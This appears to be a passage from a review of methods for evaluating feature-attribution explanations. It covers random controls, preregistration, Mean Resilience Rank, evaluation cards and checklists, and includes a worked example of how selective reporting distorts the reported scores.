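A score of 0.18 is hard to interpret without knowing what score chance would produce. Zhou, Huang and Li want every genomics paper to include random importance scores as a control, and they suggest a second control that runs the explanation method on DNA sequences with their letters shuffled. They also ask researchers to use at least three different kinds of explanation methods and measure how much they agree. If the methods strongly disagree or do about as well as chance, they advise stopping, because the explanations are probably unreliable.

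The advice to stop makes sense when a method can't beat the random control. Disagreement is weaker evidence, because two methods can compute different quantities, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP do for the model that returns the smaller of two numbers. Sarpong and Commey suggest a series of checks before anyone treats a disagreement as substantive:

- Do both methods explain the same output, and do they divide the input into the same features?
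- Do they use the same replacement values and the same meaning of a missing feature?
- Has each method used enough samples or steps for its numbers to settle?

A strict stopping rule could also reject a faithful method because two unfaithful ones disagree with it. Publishing all three methods' scores on the same inputs would be more useful, because readers could see both the disagreement and whether the authors' preferred method did better than the others.

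### Fixing the settings or averaging over them

Preregistration limits analytic flexibility because researchers record the settings, test inputs and success criterion, with a date, before testing begins. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that cheap experiments need it more than expensive ones, because cost doesn't discourage researchers from trying variants until one works. This is its reply to critics who see no point in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Deletion tests are often this cheap, so the same argument applies to them. The plan doesn't have to include a hypothesis test. Researchers can instead register a metric and the score that would count as good enough.

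Preregistration works better for the final test of a method than for its development, because researchers can't foresee every choice they will make while developing it. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* suggests stating the range of settings being considered, or how the researchers will choose among them. Researchers could experiment freely on one set of images, then register a single test on images they haven't used.

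Researchers may also have to register a plan after some runs have finished. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a study of programs that extract relationships from text, shows how to do this openly. The team froze its plan on 3 October 2026, stored a digital fingerprint that would reveal later edits, and logged the time of every change. It also disclosed that, in one set of training runs, three took place before the freeze and ten after it.

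For explanation methods that involve chance, Hinns and colleagues recommend declaring the random seeds in advance or combining results over several seeds. They also want providers to state how long a search ran, preferably as a number of steps, because a faster computer completes more steps in a minute.

Wickstrøm and colleagues take the opposite approach and use all the defensible settings. Their Mean Resilience Rank (MRR) orders the M explanation methods by score under each setting, giving 0 to the lowest score and M − 1 to the highest. It then divides the ranks by M and averages them over the set A of accepted settings:

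MRR(method) = 1/|A| · Σ (rank under setting a) / M, summed over every setting a in A

For deletion, where low scores are good, a low MRR is good too. Here is the calculation for the two MNIST settings that put different methods first:

| Method | Rank with noise | Rank with blurring | MRR over these two settings | MRR over all 18 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Saliency | 0 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
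| KernelSHAP | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

Saliency ranks first over two settings and last over all 18, so the ranking depends heavily on which settings count as acceptable. Wickstrøm's team warn that a badly chosen set could make manipulation easier. Over four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and Saliency 0.41, so LRP's lead over KernelSHAP is too small to mean much.

Some of the published figures also look wrong. With three methods, the values for each dataset must add up to 1, but those for the chest X-rays add up to 0.91. For ImageNet, LRP has an average of 0.26 with a spread of zero, which would mean every setting gave 0.26, but a single setting can only give 0, 0.33 or 0.67.

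The MRR also depends on which other methods are included in the comparison. Suppose LRP beats Saliency in two of three settings. Researchers then add two weak methods that come last in those two settings but rank between Saliency and LRP in the third. LRP's ranks are now 0, 0 and 3, and Saliency's are 1, 1 and 0, so Saliency has the better average although neither method has changed. Ranks also don't show the size of the differences, so authors should report the underlying scores as well.

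Testing all 18 settings takes much more computing but is often feasible. For an ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the usual patch size requires 224 runs of the network per heatmap, while all 18 settings together require 4,704, or 21 times as many. With three methods and 100 photographs, that makes about 1.4 million runs, which a modern graphics card can probably finish in under an hour for the small network in the study. A 21-fold increase could be impractical for a large language model, or for a test such as ROAR that retrains the network each time.

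Averaging over settings doesn't make a metric valid. If every replacement value tested produces strange images, an explanation method that exploits strange images can score well under all of them.

### Saying what a score means

Gipiškis and Kurasova proposed the XAI Evaluation Card in May 2026 to make metrics easier to judge. They drew on eleven surveys, which found among other things that papers introduce metrics without saying which property they measure and rarely discuss why metrics disagree. The card is a form with twelve fields, which authors fill in when they introduce a new metric. The fields most relevant to selective reporting ask for:

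- the property the metric should measure, and the assumptions behind it
- the gaming risk, meaning how a method could score well without being better in that respect
- the known cases in which the metric fails or misleads
- evidence on how sensitive the metric is to its settings
- which property takes priority when this metric conflicts with another

The gaming-risk field is the most valuable of these because authors have little reason to volunteer that information. According to the sample card for deletion, deletion should take priority over insertion when the user needs to know which features the model requires, such as in a safety audit.

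The same sample card describes a method that games deletion as getting a "high" score, although a low score is better on this metric. The form has no field for which direction is better. It also has no field for how a particular explanation method performed, so a paper could include a complete card and still show only three chosen heatmaps.

Sarpong and Commey published a ten-item checklist in July 2026 for papers that use feature attributions. Authors who follow it state which model output they explain, what counts as a feature, which replacement value they use, and how many samples and which random seeds produced the results. They also report at least one randomisation test, one faithfulness metric and one stability metric, and list the failures likely in their setting.

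Two illustrative examples show that reporting the ten items takes little space. The one for a credit model fits in a paragraph and includes a warning that income is correlated (0.71) with the ratio of debt to income, so SHAP may understate their joint effect. But it covers only one applicant, reports an infidelity of 0.012, and omits how that applicant was chosen and what infidelity random scores would have achieved. The example for an image classifier reports an insertion score of 0.74 without the number of images or the spread. A paper could therefore complete all ten items and still not reveal average performance. Adding the number of inputs, the selection rule, the distribution of scores and a random control would fix this.

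Scores from different papers are easier to compare if everyone calculates them with the same software and settings. The checklist recommends the Quantus package, and Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest a public database of results built with Quantus and OpenXAI, another open evaluation toolkit. But the weaknesses of a default setting affect everyone who uses it, and a large toolkit gives researchers more metrics to choose from after they see the results.

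General toolkits may also miss what matters in a particular field. Zhou, Huang and Li point out that DNA has long-range dependencies and short binding patterns that photographs lack, so a method that does well on photographs may fail on DNA. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, summarises a 2025 seminar that tried to standardise experiments for particular uses, such as improving a medical model, auditing a hiring system or deciding which patients need intensive care. One speaker, Timo Speith, had found nearly 250 proposed evaluation properties in 160 publications, which suggests that a single test for every purpose is unrealistic.

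Lan's team want to keep checking claims after publication. They describe two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how a small network had learned a mathematical operation. A later paper found that both were partly right but couldn't be compared directly because their methods differed. The team propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and corrections too small for a paper of their own. Software would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, and warn everyone following the claim if one of them turned out to be false. Failed attempts could also appear there, if researchers choose to post them.

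### From basic statistics to laboratory experiments

Zhou, Huang and Li arrange their seven guidelines by effort, so that a small team knows where to start:

| Effort | What researchers should do |
|---|---|
| Low (mandatory) | Use at least three explanation methods. Include random controls. Set numerical criteria before looking at the explanations. Report the distribution of scores over all test samples. |
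| Moderate | Test faithfulness by masking the top-ranked positions, and by keeping only those positions, and compare the results with random masking. Repeat the tests for confident and uncertain predictions and for different kinds of DNA. |
| High | Run laboratory experiments on targets drawn at random from across the range of importance scores. Include positive and negative controls, preregister the targets, and report every result. |

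The mandatory tier alone would change a lot in a field where nearly half of the surveyed papers relied on visual inspection, but it doesn't require a faithfulness test. A team could follow all four low-effort guidelines by measuring how well the explanations overlap with known binding sites, which would give a reliable average for plausibility. Testing whether the explanations describe the model requires the middle tier as well. Zhou's team apparently didn't follow their own advice completely, because their main deletion and insertion results compare five methods with one another but not with random masking.

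Only 2.81% of the surveyed papers included laboratory experiments to check their explanations. Choosing targets at random matters a great deal in such experiments. If a laboratory tests only the ten positions with the highest importance and finds that eight affect the gene, it can't tell whether the ranking is useful, because eight out of ten low-ranked positions might affect the gene too. A random sample from the top, middle and bottom of the range would show whether higher scores mean larger effects.

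Even a perfect laboratory result doesn't show how the model makes its predictions, because the experiment tests only the biology. If a model relies on the share of Gs and Cs in a sequence, an explanation that wrongly attributes its predictions to the true binding site would still pass the experiment. Laboratory experiments therefore can't replace faithfulness tests.

### A worked report

Suppose researchers test a new method on 200 random photographs, with a faithfulness score from 0 to 1 where higher is better. The method scores 0.9 on 20 photographs and 0.1 on the other 180. A paper that prints the best three examples shows an average of 0.9, but the full results are quite different:

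- The mean is (20 × 0.9 + 180 × 0.1)/200 = 0.18.
- The median is 0.1.
- If the researchers defined success beforehand as a score above 0.5, the success rate is 20/200 = 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 15%.

The interval applies to photographs drawn in the same way, and its width depends mainly on sample size. So a sample of 200 is about as informative for a collection of a million photographs as for one of ten thousand.

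Now add a control and a rival. Random importance scores get 0.1 on every photograph, and an older method gets 0.15 on every photograph. The researchers also find two other replacement values that are equally defensible. With these, the new method's mean falls to 0.13 and 0.12, while the older method stays at 0.15. Each proposal would have disclosed something different:

| Proposal | What readers would learn |
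|---|---|
| A stated selection rule | The three examples are the best of 200. |
| Three random examples | Usually only failures, since all three fail with a probability of 73%. |
| The full distribution | The method works on one photograph in ten. |
| The middle example from each AggAtt group | Two successes and four failures. |
| A random control | On 180 photographs, the method does no better than chance. |
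| A rival on the same inputs | The older method does slightly better than chance everywhere but never reaches 0.5. |
| Mean Resilience Rank (here higher is better) | 0.17 for the new method and 0.33 for the older one, although the new one wins under the first setting. |
| Preregistration | Whether the researchers chose the first setting and the 0.5 threshold before seeing the scores. |
| XAI Evaluation Card | How a method might reach 0.9 without being faithful. |
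| Attribution checklist | The output explained, the replacement value, the seeds and the result of a randomisation test. |

The best two of the six groups in the AggAtt row contain only ten photographs between them, while each of the middle groups contains 90. Each group supplies one example, so two of the six examples are successes, and a reader who ignores the labels might think the method works a third of the time. Authors should therefore print the size of each group beside its example.

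The mean can also mislead. Under the first setting, the new method's mean of 0.18 beats the older method's 0.15, but none of the new method's scores on individual photographs is near 0.18. Someone who sees only the two means might expect the new method to be slightly better on every photograph, when it is much better on 20 and worse on 180.

### Objections to fuller testing

A method with a low average success rate can still work very well for a particular use. Suppose all 20 successes come from the 25 photographs with a plain background. The method then works on 80% of such photographs, so someone who makes catalogue pictures might be right to choose it despite its overall rate of 10%. Reporting results separately for different kinds of input, as the middle tier of the genomics guidelines requires, would reveal this.

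But if researchers compare enough backgrounds, colours and breeds, some group will look good by luck. Even the 80% has a wide interval, from about 61% to 91%, and that isn't adjusted for the number of groups compared. The remedy is to state the new claim and test it on fresh photographs with plain backgrounds.

The time and resources required are a weaker objection to basic statistics than to the more demanding proposals. A deletion test with 224 steps on 200 photographs needs 44,800 runs of the network, which takes little computation for an image classifier. Laboratory work is far more expensive, and preregistration takes time. *Reproducibility* (2025) cites a survey in which researchers said preregistration had caused more stress and made projects longer, though they still recommended it overall. Lan's team concede that exhaustive testing requires too much computation on the largest models,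 but testing a random sample avoids much of it.

Requiring everyone to report a metric makes it harder to stop people from optimising for it. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) lists such optimisation among the ways to manipulate an evaluation, and the tricks with deleted words and pixels show that it can work. A gaming-risk field warns readers about gaming but doesn't prevent it. It helps to include a test that the developers didn't train on, preferably one with a planted feature that the model demonstrably uses. That test will also lose some value if developers start optimising for it.

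Lan's team also respond to the worry that standards would stifle new ideas. They want guidelines that set only minimum requirements and that researchers can revise, and they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. This seems the right balance for an immature field, since asking researchers to say how many examples they looked at hardly restricts their creativity.

No form can reveal a run that the authors leave out. In the worked example, they could test 20 versions of their method, register only the best one and fill in every field truthfully. Fresh random inputs would still give readers some protection, because a version that did well on the old photographs by luck would probably do worse on new ones, but they wouldn't protect against a setting that reliably favours the method. Hinns and colleagues therefore want industries such as banking to agree on common procedures,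 so that a provider has fewer choices to hide. An independent tester would provide similar protection by picking the inputs and settings after the developers submit their method.

### Have the proposals changed anything?

There are small signs that researchers are adopting these practices. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adapts AggAtt to its own test and shows the middle example from each group for every method it compares. Mahale's preregistered study of circuits shows that researchers can follow a preregistered plan when studying network internals. Several machine learning conferences have hosted workshops that accepted only preregistered studies, but *Reproducibility* noted in October 2025 that AI venues did not require preregistration.

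The newest proposals are still mostly plans. Sarpong and Commey offer their checklist "not as a community-ratified standard", and Lan's team say their platform has not yet gathered active users. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest introducing their card at workshops first and adding it to the reproducibility checklists that major conferences already use. They think a requirement enforced by reviewers would probably work best. A separate proposal with almost the same name, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), covers AI evaluations in general, including whether a test's developers publicly registered its design before building it.

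None of the papers proposing AggAtt, the Mean Resilience Rank, the XAI Evaluation Card, the attribution checklist or the genomics guidelines shows that its proposal has reduced selective reporting. Supporters can point to model cards, which describe what an AI model does and for whom and are now widely used, and to biologists' minimum reporting standard for certain gene experiments. But wide use of a form doesn't show that it makes papers more honest or complete.

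Researchers could test whether a checklist improves reporting by comparing papers from workshops that adopt one with papers from similar workshops that don't. They could count how many papers in each group state a selection rule, show a failure and include a random control. Comparing counts before and after adoption would be less convincing, because the share of papers with quantitative tests was already rising slightly before any of these proposals existed. Replications would also help show whether papers that follow a checklist have more reliable results, but Nava Tintarev told the 2025 seminar that the field has produced few replications.
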